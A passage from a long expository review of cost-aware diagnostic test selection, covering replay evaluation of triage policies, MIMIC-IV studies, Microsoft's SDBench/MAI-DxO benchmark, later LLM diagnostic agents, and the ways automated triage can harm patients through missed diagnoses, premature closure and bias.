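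The trial also can't show that the method works when real doctors choose the tests. All 743 men had complete results, and the researchers removed some of those results using a rule based only on recorded information, so the assumption about doctors' orders was true by design. In their simulations, COST-Q helped most when one of its two models was wrong. When both were right, learning from complete records alone could do equally well.

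#### Learning from logged orders

In *ExOSITO*, Ji, Amaral and colleagues (2025) learn from the blood tests that doctors ordered in intensive care. Copying these orders would also copy the doctors' habit of ordering too many tests, so the researchers add clinical rules. One rule requires a blood count if the patient has had a transfusion in the past 48 hours. The tests that the rules require form each patient's minimum set, and the maximum set adds whatever the doctor ordered.

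A forecasting model predicts the patient's condition, and the system uses both this forecast and the patient's recorded history to recommend the next day's tests. Clinicians can see the forecast, and they make the final decision. The system also estimates how often doctors made each choice for similar patients and tries to avoid choices supported by little data.

Ji and colleagues report that their system's orders cost less than the doctors' own and omit no vital test. But clinical rules shape the reward that the system learns from, so this result depends on how well the rules identify vital tests. The method also assumes that results are missing at random, that the record contains everything relevant to the doctors' choices, and that every possible order has some chance of being placed for every patient. The last assumption is hard to meet when there are many tests, since 20 tests allow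 more than a million orders.

The maximum set excludes any test that the doctor overlooked and no rule required. ExOSITO can learn to cut unnecessary tests, but it therefore has little chance of finding the high-risk patients whom doctors fail to test.

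## Testing on stored patient records

Before a triage system chooses tests for real patients, its developers can try it on patients whose results and diagnoses are already on file. In this kind of trial, called replay, a program hides the recorded results and reveals only those the system pays for. With the framework by Schütz and colleagues, one patient's replay works like this:

1. The program hides the patient's results, apart from any that are free.
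2. The system looks at the visible results and either requests a panel or stops.
3. The program reveals the panel's recorded results and adds its price to the bill. If the price would break the budget, the program treats the request as a decision to stop.
4. Once the system has stopped, a predictor gives its diagnosis, and the program compares this with the recorded one.

Suppose a stored chest-pain patient had pneumonia, a positive infection panel and a negative clot panel. At λ = 0.005, the system requests the infection panel and then stops, with the probability of pneumonia at 69%. The replay records a correct diagnosis at a cost of $10, and the clot panel's result stays hidden.

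Replaying stored records is cheap and harms nobody, but it can only return recorded results. When the system requests a panel the patient never had, the developers can forbid the request, report the result as missing, or fill in a value. Forbidding the request limits the system to panels the doctors ordered for that patient. In two small datasets, Bingham filled each gap with the median value, so a policy could spend budget on a panel and get a typical result that nobody had measured.

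### What the measures miss

The table shows the results that a large replay of chest-pain patients' records would give. The last two columns assume that doctors scan everyone whose final probability of embolism is above 2%.

| Panels ordered | Bill | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Log-loss | Patients scanned | Embolisms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 70% | 0.275 | 0.746 | 100% | 100% |
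| Infection | $10 | 83% | 0.545 | 0.530 | 100% | 100% |
| Both | $25 | 83% | 0.545 | 0.484 | 38% | 95% |

The clot panel spares 62% of patients a scan but doesn't change accuracy or macro-F1, because embolism is never the most probable diagnosis. Each common measure has a gap of this kind:

- Accuracy is the share of patients whose most probable diagnosis is correct. Rare diseases hardly affect it.
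- Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the diagnoses, with equal weight for each. Rare diseases count fully, but so do harmless ones.
- Log-loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the true diagnosis. It uses the whole belief but, like EIG, treats all confusions alike.
- Calibration error is the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy. A system that gives every patient the prior probabilities can have no gap at all, although it can't tell patients apart.
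- Average spending hides how the money is shared out. A policy that spends $20 on everybody has the same average as one that spends $40 on half the patients and nothing on the rest.
- Stop rate is the share of patients for whom the system chooses to stop. A high rate may mean that the patients were easy or that the system has collapsed.
- Sensitivity for a dangerous condition reaches 100% if the system flags everybody.

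*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), a guidance article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, warns that poorly performing models can lead to wrong decisions that harm patients and raise costs. A measure called net benefit scores decisions by subtracting false alarms from cases found, with false alarms weighted according to the action threshold. At a 2% threshold, a needless scan counts for 2/98 of an embolism found. Ordering both panels has a net benefit of 0.0475 − 0.335 × 2/98 = 0.041 per patient, compared with 0.031 for scanning everybody.

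Developers can also fix the sensitivity in advance. Wang set a threshold intended to catch 90% of deteriorations in intensive care. On records from 14 US hospitals that the program had not seen before, it ordered no blood draw in 37% of the monitoring periods. It missed about 49 deteriorations per 1,000 of these periods, compared with 51 when the model had every recorded result, so skipping the blood draws did not increase the misses. But it missed only 19 per 1,000 in the periods when it did order tests, so a hospital could not assume that a patient was safe because the program ordered no test.

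### Curves and baselines

A single score at a single budget can make a policy look better than it is, so researchers plot accuracy against spending. Bingham traced such a curve by changing λ for 2,000 hospital patients with a $30 limit:

| λ (nats per dollar) | Average spending | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28.48 | 0.193 |
| 0.0025 | $25.81 | 0.189 |
| 0.005 | $20.32 | 0.176 |
| 0.01 | $9.38 | 0.128 |
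| 0.02 | $2.85 | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | $0 | 0.060 |

The curve is nearly flat at the top, where saving the first $2.67 lowers macro-F1 by 0.004. Raising λ from 0.005 to 0.01 saves another $10.94 but lowers macro-F1 by 0.048. When two policies' curves cross, the better choice depends on how much the hospital will spend.

A curve means little without simple policies to compare it with. Running tests in random order shows whether choosing them carefully helps. Giving everybody the same fixed set shows whether choosing for each patient helps, and Schütz and colleagues found that on some medical datasets it hardly does. Running all the tests shows how much accuracy the policy loses by running fewer, and running none shows whether the tests improve accuracy at all. In Wang's data on kidney injury after surgery, a model with no new blood tests ranked patients almost as well as one with all of them (0.824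 against 0.830, where 1 is perfect).

In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared policies over the whole range of budgets. They trained a policy to imitate a "teacher" program that has access to the hidden results and the true diagnosis. On records of glioma, a type of brain tumour, the policy achieved 90% of the attainable gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the full cost. The attainable gain is the difference in accuracy between using all the tests and using only the free information, so a policy could achieve 90% of it even if the full set of tests gave poor diagnoses.

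Like Schütz and colleagues, they used the same predictor for every policy. They also reran the comparison after shuffling the prices among the tests. If the cheap tests happen to be the informative ones, a policy that simply picks cheap tests will appear to choose well. After the shuffle, the strongest competing policy fell from second place to last, while theirs stayed first.

### Kidney disease and intensive care

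Bingham first tested his policy on stored records of 400 people assessed for chronic kidney disease and 12,000 intensive-care patients, 14.2% of whom died in hospital. The table gives macro-F1, with average spending in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | EIG − λ × price | EIG alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, $5 | 0.903 ($3.17) | 0.903 ($3.20) | 0.688 ($4.00) |
| Kidney, $25 | 0.966 ($12.41) | 0.971 ($18.89) | 0.974 ($25.00) |
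| Intensive care, $7.40 | 0.524 ($5.14) | 0.523 ($5.30) | 0.514 ($5.82) |
| Intensive care, $25.90 | 0.608 ($16.34) | 0.595 ($21.34) | 0.572 ($23.89) |
| Intensive care, $74 | 0.625 ($22.10) | 0.630 ($39.34) | 0.671 ($74.00) |

Choosing panels by information helps most when the budget is small, especially for kidney disease. With the full budget, choosing in random order means buying every panel, which is the same as the all-tests baseline. That baseline matched or beat the penalised policy on both datasets. The kidney difference is trivial, at less than one patient out of the 80 tested in each run. The intensive-care difference is larger, although the confidence intervals just overlap.

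That difference does not show up in accuracy. At the $74 budget, all three policies led to correct predictions for about 87% of the intensive-care patients, and predicting that every patient survives would be correct for 86%.

On the intensive-care data, buying the remaining panels after the penalised policy stopped raised macro-F1 by 0.046. This doesn't support Bingham's suggestion that the policy stops once its classifier has nothing more to gain. The policy without a penalty also stopped early, with almost half its budget unspent. True EIG is never negative, so the program's estimates for the remaining panels were probably zero or below, even though some of those panels were useful.

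### The MIMIC-IV study

Bingham's largest test used 202,971 admissions to one hospital, taken from the MIMIC-IV database. The policy had to decide which of 21 acute conditions each patient had. It started with the vital signs and could spend up to $30 per admission on a choice of 30 panels, which together cost $408.80.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingham's policy | 0.180 | 26.5% | $27.07 |
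| AACO-NN | 0.169 | 24.4% | $24.28 |
| AACO | 0.162 | 23.3% | $23.48 |
| CAE | 0.145 | 23.1% | $23.31 |
| Permutation | 0.101 | 19.2% | $25.14 |
| EDDI | 0.061 | 12.3% | $3.35 |
| DIME | 0.027 | 10.3% | $0.89 |

His policy came first, but it also spent the most. It beat AACO-NN, a variant of the look-ahead method AACO, by 0.011, which is within the variation between runs. Some of that lead may come from the extra $2.79 it spent.

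The policy's largest leads are over methods that ordered very few tests. Bingham reports that seven of the nine adaptive baselines chose to stop in at least 87% of admissions, after few or no tests. A high cost penalty can cause this collapse, and he acknowledges that nobody had tuned these methods for his prices and conditions. Beating them is therefore weak evidence for his policy.

#### Figures that disagree

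Several of the study's figures conflict. The main comparison gives an accuracy of 26.5%, but a later table, also for the full test set at a $30 budget, gives 19.5%. The later table may use a stricter stopping rule, since its macro-F1 of 0.175 matches that of a run that spent $20.30. But on a smaller sample, that rule lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so it can't explain a seven-point difference.

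The lead over CAE is 0.035 in the main comparison but only 0.006 in a separate analysis that resampled individual admissions. In the suite by Schütz and colleagues, CAE picks one fixed set of tests for everybody. If Bingham used the same version and the smaller figure is right, choosing a panel for each patient was barely better here than giving everyone the same one. The resampling also used 81,190 admissions, or 40% of the total, although the study set aside only 15% for testing.

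#### What the scores mean for patients

On either accuracy figure, the system names the wrong condition for about three-quarters or more of the patients, so no doctor could rely on it to make a diagnosis. Its log-loss of 2.60 nats is equivalent to giving the true diagnosis a probability of about 7%, compared with about 6% for the prior probabilities alone, which have an entropy of 2.85 nats. The system is well calibrated, with an average error of 0.026, but mostly because its probabilities rightly reflect high uncertainty.

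An easier version of the task had only five conditions: heart attack, stroke, sepsis, pancreatitis and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The policy was right for 44.6% of those patients, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The poor results are partly due to the task itself. The system gets no account of the patient's symptoms, no scan and no physical examination. Many of the 21 conditions also occur together, such as sepsis and acute kidney injury, but the evaluation accepts only one answer. The panel for lipase and amylase, which doctors use to detect pancreatitis, costs $80.46, so no policy could buy it with a $30 budget.

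Bingham emphasises that the panels his policy selects cost 6.6% as much as the full set of 30. However, he gives no score for a system that uses all 30 panels, so the accuracy lost to the savings is unknown. He also gives no sensitivity for any of the 21 individual conditions, so the study doesn't show how many cases of pulmonary embolism, for example, the policy missed.

### Where the savings came from

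To find out which part of the policy saved money, Bingham ran several versions on the same 2,000 patients, with λ at 0.005 wherever there was a penalty:

| Version | Macro-F1 | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks panels by EIG, spends up to the budget | 0.194 | $29.05 |
| Ranks by EIG − λ × price, spends up to the budget | 0.190 | $28.52 |
| Same ranking, stops when entropy is low enough | 0.189 | $28.53 |
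| Same ranking, stops when no score is positive | 0.176 | $20.31 |

Including the price in the ranking made almost no difference. Nearly all the savings came from stopping when no panel had a positive score, which meant ordering fewer tests rather than choosing cheaper ones that were just as good. Stopping this way cut spending by 29% but made the diagnoses slightly worse, lowering macro-F1 by 7%.

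The main result, 0.180 for $27.07, comes from the version that stops on low entropy, which saved nothing in this comparison. For the full set of admissions, Bingham reports a saving of 9.8% compared with a policy with no penalty that spent an average of exactly $30.00. Panel prices rarely add up to exactly $30, and the same policy spent $28.48 on the smaller sample, so the real saving is probably smaller.

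### Results from later in the stay

In the main MIMIC-IV test, the policy could request any result from the whole hospital stay, including results of tests that doctors ordered after they had made the diagnosis or begun treatment. For example, doctors may give warfarin to a patient with an embolism and then check how slowly the blood clots. Revealing this result "on arrival" in a replay is what researchers call leakage, because it gives the system evidence of the treatment, and so of the diagnosis.

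Bingham acknowledges the problem and considers a fixed decision time the more suitable clinical evaluation. He therefore also reports results for 64,766 admissions in which the policy, again with a $30 budget, could use only tests that the patient had in the first 12 hours.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bingham's policy | 0.188 | $17.28 |
| EDDI | 0.170 | $22.12 |
| CAE | 0.151 | $24.40 |
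| DIME | 0.102 | $25.73 |

This is better evidence for the policy, which had the highest score and the lowest spending, and beat EDDI in all five runs. It also shows that the other methods don't always collapse. EDDI and DIME bought almost nothing in the main test but spent over $20 here, and EDDI's macro-F1 was almost three times as high as in the main test. The comparison leaves out AACO and AACO-NN, the closest competitors in the main test. The score of 0.188 isn't an improvement on 0.180, because the patients are different, and it is just as low in clinical terms.

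The 12-hour limit removes most, but not all, of the leakage from later care, because a policy's first selection can still be a result from hour 11. The study also excluded admissions with too few early tests, so it can't show how the policy would work for patients whom doctors had failed to test.

More records would not solve these problems. Li and colleagues tested DISC, another system that weighs diagnostic accuracy against examination costs, on 43 million examination records from 680,000 patients. A dataset that large keeps chance errors small, but if results from later care are mixed in, every patient's replay has the same bias.

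### Clues in the doctors' orders

Even an early result can make a replay misleading, because the doctor's decision to order the test is a clue to how sick the patient is. Wang measured how much this could matter by adding made-up panels to real intensive-care records. The panels' values were random noise, but sicker patients were more likely to have them on file.

Four methods that did not correct for doctors' choices of tests had excellent ranking scores in replay, from 0.92 to 0.94. Wang then made results available only for tests the system requested, as would happen in a hospital. The scores fell by 15 to 22 percentage points, and at half the full budget nearly all the panels these methods selected were useless. Wang's own method, which corrects for the doctors' choices, lost only about one point and performed best when the system ordered the tests.

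Wang invented the useless panels and made the link with illness strong, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to a real hospital. But the same effect may also have appeared, more weakly, in unaltered records. On two of the intensive-care datasets, removing the correction slightly raised the replay score, which Wang attributes to the clues in the doctors' orders. A developer who chose between the two versions by replay alone would have picked the one without the correction.

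## Testing in simulated consultations

In a simulated consultation, a language model plays the patient and the laboratory. It can answer any question and report a result for any test, while a replay of stored records has results only for tests that were ordered. The simulation also tests information gathering, which exam-style questions leave out. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that most studies of language models in medicine supply a finished case description, whereas clinicians have to gather the facts as they go.

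### Microsoft's benchmark

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, introduced SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. One case runs like this:

1. The system reads a summary of two or three sentences, which gives little more than the patient's age and main complaint.
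2. It asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It can ask several questions or order several tests at once.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis. It reveals only findings that the system has specifically requested, and it refuses vague requests.
4. If the published case doesn't contain a finding, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case, and doesn't say that it has done so.
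5. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another model acts as judge and compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
6. A program adds up the bill. It takes test prices from a list that a large US health system published in 2023, and it charges $300 per visit, where a visit is a run of questions that ends when the system orders a test.

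Physicians checked both models. They flagged 8 of 508 gatekeeper responses as possibly inappropriate and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought the judge had graded four of those five too strictly.

Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through cases using the same chat interface to the gatekeeper. The table compares them with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and with MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for organising a language model (here o3) into a simulated team of doctors.

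| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO teams combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the other figures cover all 304. The difference in cases doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised them.

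The combined teams cost $4,787 more per case than the budgeted version and yield 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, so each extra correct diagnosis costs about $85,000.

*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, compared with four times as accurate in the 2025 figures.

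### How MAI-DxO chooses tests

One language model plays five roles, and several of them resemble parts of the mathematics:

| Role | Task | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities | The belief |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses | The EIG of a panel |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis | None |
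| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little | The cost penalty |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks test names and consistency | None |

In the budgeted version, a separate call to a language model estimates the bill so far and the price of each proposed test. The team can then drop tests before ordering. It commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold.

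In MAI-DxO, the model writes a short argument for a test and never calculates EIG, which would require averaging over the test's possible results. In one published transcript, it chose a blood test for the antibody IgG4 because the test was inexpensive and a marked rise would strongly support its leading diagnosis. It gave no probability for a marked rise and discussed no other result.

These written arguments can still save money. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 pursued a diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO first asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

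With o3, the roles mainly saved money. When no budget was set, they cut the bill by 40%, but the accuracy gain of 3.3 percentage points was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy. However, the prompt for o3 without the roles included an instruction to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost. Adding a sentence about spending less might have produced some of the same saving.

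Nori and colleagues also compared ordering tests one at a time with ordering them in groups of up to three. On the 56 newest cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.9% of the time either way, but the average bill per patient was $3,991 for single tests and $5,084 for groups. Grouping cost more because the system paid for tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary. These bills do not include any charge for the longer wait when tests are ordered one at a time.

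### Objections to the benchmark

SDBench contains no patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition, so a system can suspect something serious every time and be right. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms and don't know whether the gains extend to everyday illness. In our chest-pain example, 70% of patients have a strained muscle, and a good triage system has to recognise when they need no more tests. The version in *Science* partly addresses this gap. According to Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, it adds emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV, on which the simulated team was also more accurate than generalist physicians.

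The physicians were under an unusual ban on search engines, reference sites and language models, and all of them were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that a search could have found the published answers and that some search engines now show AI-generated hints. Those reasons justify the ban, but the 20% therefore describes generalists working from memory on cases chosen for their difficulty. A comparison with a hospital team would be more informative.

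A harder problem is that the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents findings. Microsoft first had it answer "Not Available" when a result was missing, but the player could then infer what the original doctors had not investigated. Invented results removed that clue, but they can also point to the diagnosis. In the transcript with the IgG4 test, the gatekeeper invented a normal IgG4 level, and the system dropped its first suspected diagnosis. The gatekeeper then invented biopsy and leg X-ray results that fitted Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues.

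Real tests are sometimes negative in patients who have the disease, but the results the gatekeeper invents may be too typical of the diagnosis. If the gatekeeper always returned the most likely result for the true diagnosis, the infection panel would be positive in every patient with pneumonia and in nobody else, and its EIG would rise from 0.216 to 0.562 nats. The physicians who reviewed the 508 responses looked for leaks and premature disclosures, so their review wouldn't show whether results were positive as often as they should be.

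The simulated patients also report their symptoms and histories unusually reliably. The gatekeeper answers questions about symptoms in the clinical language of a well-kept record, and Nori and colleagues describe it as an oracle. The $795 diagnosis depended on a patient admitting to drinking hand sanitiser when asked. Replacing a test with a question saves money only if the answer is true, and real patients may well hide something like this. Results from SDBench therefore can't show how much of the saving would remain if patients misreported in the ways that VeriSim and MedDialBench simulate.

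Finally, the bill counts only money, so a risky biopsy costs no more than a scan with the same price.

### Later systems

Five later studies take different approaches to choosing tests. They use different cases, prices and marking schemes, so results can only be meaningfully compared within each study.

#### Learning from graded cases

*EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 915 real cases and a system that learns as it works through them. After each case, a language model reads the transcript, the final score and the total cost, then labels individual questions and tests, for example as "high yield" or "inefficient". Another model turns these labels into written rules and memories for the next case. He, Liu and colleagues report that the system made better diagnoses at lower cost than other self-improving systems in experiments that included Gemini 3 Pro and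 GPT-5.1.

These labels are assigned after a test's result is known, whereas EIG is calculated beforehand. A grader that scored tests only by the fall in uncertainty would give the chest-pain patient's infection panel a low score whenever it came back positive, although it is the best test to buy first. The benchmark also brings back the clue that Microsoft removed, because a request for an unrecorded test returns "not available", even though the simulated patient invents answers to questions the record doesn't cover.

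#### Scoring tests from a knowledge graph

GraphDx, by Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to build a graph of diseases, findings and tests. For each disease, the graph records whether a finding is a hallmark, common, rare or impossible. To score a test, the program adds up the value of the findings the test could verify, then divides by one plus the product of the test's cost and invasiveness. A finding is valuable if it is relevant to the leading diagnoses and more typical of some than of others.

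Tan and colleagues present this as a fast substitute for information gain, but the two can disagree. A finding that is equally typical of every leading diagnosis can't separate them, so its EIG among them is zero. GraphDx still gives it a positive score because it is relevant.

On 200 cases adapted from medical exam questions, GraphDx raised the success rate of the language model DeepSeek-V3 from 67.8% to 88.7% and cut the average cost of tests from $1,062 to $537. The graph ranks the diagnoses as well as the tests, so this gain isn't due to test selection alone. MAI-DxO, which the researchers ran on the same model, cost $2,460 per case. It did badly on the smaller Llama-3.3, although Microsoft had found that it helped Llama models.

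#### Training a small model to choose

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 23,377 MIMIC-IV cases. When the model is uncertain which step to take next during training, the program tries several options, simulates a few steps further, and scores the outcomes. The score is one point for a correct diagnosis, minus penalties for the number of tests, their cost and any request for an unavailable test. The program rewards the model if its choice scores higher than the alternatives. This reward is closer to the value of information than to EIG because it favours tests that lead to a correct diagnosis. Once trained, the model chooses the next step without calculating a score.

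The table shows accuracy, with the average test bill in brackets.

| Model | MIMIC-IV | ClinicalBench | Private hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same small model, before this training | 32.4% ($40) | 44.9% ($20) | 26.0% ($35) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% ($84) | 54.3% ($44) | 33.0% ($75) |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% ($63) | 56.0% ($18) | 37.0% ($67) |
| CDPR | 53.1% ($37) | 59.1% ($17) | 30.1% ($17) |

CDPR did best on new patients from the database it had trained on. At the private hospital, it spent a quarter as much as GPT-5.4, but its accuracy was seven percentage points lower, which suggests that it had learned to stop testing too early for those patients. Another concern is that the penalty for unavailable tests trains the model to copy doctors' omissions, because "unavailable" in stored records usually means that no doctor ordered the test.

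#### Information minus cost, with the answer showing

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, come closest to the penalised score. Their system decides whether to buy another kind of evidence, such as laboratory investigations or an image, and stops when none has a positive value:

Value = fall in entropy + bonus for a wider gap between the top two diagnoses − λ × cost

But this formula uses the actual fall in entropy, not the expected one. The program shows the language model the patient's real result before the test is bought and measures how the belief changes. A hospital can't do this because it has to run the test to get the result.

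The formula also replaces any negative change in certainty with zero. Suppose the chest-pain patient's infection panel would come back positive. Entropy would rise and the gap between the top two diagnoses would narrow from 0.450 to 0.448, so the formula would set both terms to zero and the panel's value would be negative. With no better test available, the system would stop and diagnose muscle strain without buying the result that would make pneumonia the most likely diagnosis.

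In a comparison using GPT-4o on published image-based cases, ActiveMedAgent was right 62.5% of the time with an average of 2.0 purchases, while MAI-DxO was right 61.0% of the time with an average of 3.5. Ma and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the hidden result and instead treats phrases such as "rule out" in the model's written reasoning as signs that a test would be informative. Its accuracy was 60.5%, slightly below MAI-DxO's. With about 380 cases, accuracy differences this small could be due to chance.

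#### Decision agents on hospital records

In November 2026, Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 12 diseases. Its model assigns a probability to each possible next step rather than writing text, and a fixed rule carries out the most probable step. Within a group of laboratory tests, the rule orders every test with at least a 50% predicted probability of being needed now. It uses neither an information score nor the test's price.

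Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of admissions. An agent that reasons in text was right in 86.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Decision2Care took about two seconds per patient, while the text-based agent took over 90 seconds. Running all 546 cases cost $1.31 for Decision2Care and $79.70 for the agent with Claude Sonnet 5, not counting the medical tests.

Because the model records its probabilities, Bao and colleagues could measure how much each test result changed them. For one patient whose history suggested an inflamed gallbladder, the probability of pulmonary embolism began at 5%, as in our example, then rose to 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan. In 75% of the runs where at least one step raised the probability of the true disease by 20 percentage points or more, the largest rise followed a test included in guidelines for that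 disease. A randomly chosen step would have been such a test about 30% of the time.

Decision2Care therefore often found the informative test without calculating a score. It also gathered routine blood test results that it hardly needed, since removing them changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. The study used recorded results, so it has the same limits as other replays, and only 15 of the patients had an embolism.

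### Has a score beaten the model's own choice?

| System | What guides the choice of tests | Calculates EIG? |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | Written argument between roles | No |
| EvoClinician | Rules and memories from graded cases | No, it grades tests afterwards |
| GraphDx | Relevance and contrast in a graph, divided by a cost term | No, it uses a substitute |
| CDPR | A trained model's choice | No, its training rewards correct, cheap diagnoses |
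| ActiveMedAgent | A trained controller, with a value-based stopping rule | No, it uses the actual result |
| Decision2Care | The model's probability for each step | No |

None of these systems averages over a test's possible results, so they don't show whether EIG improves on a strong model's judgment. ACTMED does average over simulated results. It chose tests better than unaided GPT-4o on two of its three small datasets, though poor calibration makes the diabetes result harder to interpret.

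Ma and colleagues report a less favourable result for a greedy rule based on entropy. They ran GPT-4o with several ways of choosing evidence in a stress test with added distractors. With the entropy rule, it was right 53.5% of the time at an average cost of $1,084. When GPT-4o itself judged whether more evidence was worth the price, it was right 57.7% of the time at $1,034. Their trained controller beat both, with 61.7% at $787, but it benefited from the hidden results.

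GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may gain less from a score. In the most recent of these results, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 chose tests by its own reasoning, and Bao and colleagues did not try adding a score. The o3 results suggest that a score might help a strong model more with spending than with accuracy. Researchers could test this by running one strong model twice on the same cases, with the same prices and budget, first letting it choose the tests itself and then having it follow the EIG score.

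## How automated triage can harm patients, and how safety is argued

A test-selection system can save money on average and still harm particular patients. Samadian and colleagues cite estimates that emergency departments misdiagnose about 5.7% of their patients, and that nearly 39% of the serious harm involves critical conditions such as stroke, heart attack and pulmonary embolism. These conditions are often unlikely in any one patient, so an information score gives them little weight. The usual measure of this harm is undertriage, giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition requires. Overtriage, the opposite error, takes staff and beds away from other patients.

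### How design choices reach the patient

Among 1,000 patients like the one with chest pain, 50 have an embolism. At λ = 0.005, the system orders the infection panel for all 1,000 and the clot panel for none. If staff act on the most probable diagnosis, 30 of the 50 go home with a diagnosis of muscle strain and the other 20 get antibiotics for pneumonia. Staff miss all 50 embolisms because of the value someone set for λ, which weighs information against test costs, even though nobody at the hospital decided to miss them.

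A system can also miss an emergency by leaving it off the list of possible diagnoses before scoring any test. A test that could only detect an unlisted disease has an expected gain of zero, so the system has no reason to choose it. Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026) reports a study of 21 language models on 29 written cases. Given complete information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

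A triage system that is wrongly confident stops testing too soon, because its belief has little entropy left for the next panel to remove. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed nine language models 1,050 case reports, one observation at a time, and let them decide when to answer. Other language models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence singled out one diagnosis. The smallest model answered before that point in 99% of cases, and five larger ones did so in 25 to 50%. Turning on extended reasoning raised the rate of early answers to at least 94% in all seven models tested that way. When the researchers blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

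Laboratory panels may make premature answers more likely. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), laboratory results triggered them even when the model had been instructed to wait. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models patient questions that lacked essential details. The models answered prematurely 5 to 36% of the time when a question contained signs of urgency, but 73 to 96% of the time when it looked low-risk, as a question about an apparent pulled muscle would.

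More evidence may not improve a language model's triage estimates. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models increasingly long portions of conversations between triage nurses and patients. In the four models whose probabilities they could read, the average surprise at the true urgency level rose by 0.74 to 1.82 nats between the opening exchange and the end. If a model's beliefs were coherent, the average surprise would fall as results arrived, by the amount EIG predicts. A system built on these models could spend its budget on information that makes its answers worse.

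Each extra query also takes time. Suppose the clot panel takes an hour. For the patient with a 4.2% probability of embolism, ordering the panel first is still better than scanning immediately, unless the delay adds more than about 24 units of loss for a patient with an embolism, a quarter of the loss from missing the embolism. At a 15% probability, the limit falls to about 2 units.

False positives lead to procedures that carry risks. Of 1,000 patients with a negative infection panel, about 300 would get a false positive from the clot panel and then a scan. The scan may show a harmless nodule that leads to a biopsy. Larger panels produce more false positives. If ten independent tests are each falsely positive in 5% of healthy people, about 40% of healthy people will have at least one false positive.

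Probabilities go out of date when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the hospital starts receiving more people who have just had surgery, and the share of chest-pain patients with an embolism doubles to 10% while strains become less common. After a negative infection panel, the true probability of embolism is 8.6%, but the system still reports 4.2%.

The system's probabilities may have been wrong from the start for a group whose illnesses doctors have often missed. If doctors recorded half of one group's embolisms as muscle strain, the system would report a 2.1% probability of embolism for that group instead of 4.2%. Language models add their own biases. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited five of them for gender bias in emergency triage. In cases where changing the patient's gender changed the assigned urgency, DeepSeek-V3.1 undertriaged the woman about twice as often as the man, while GPT-4.1-Nano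 showed no clear difference.

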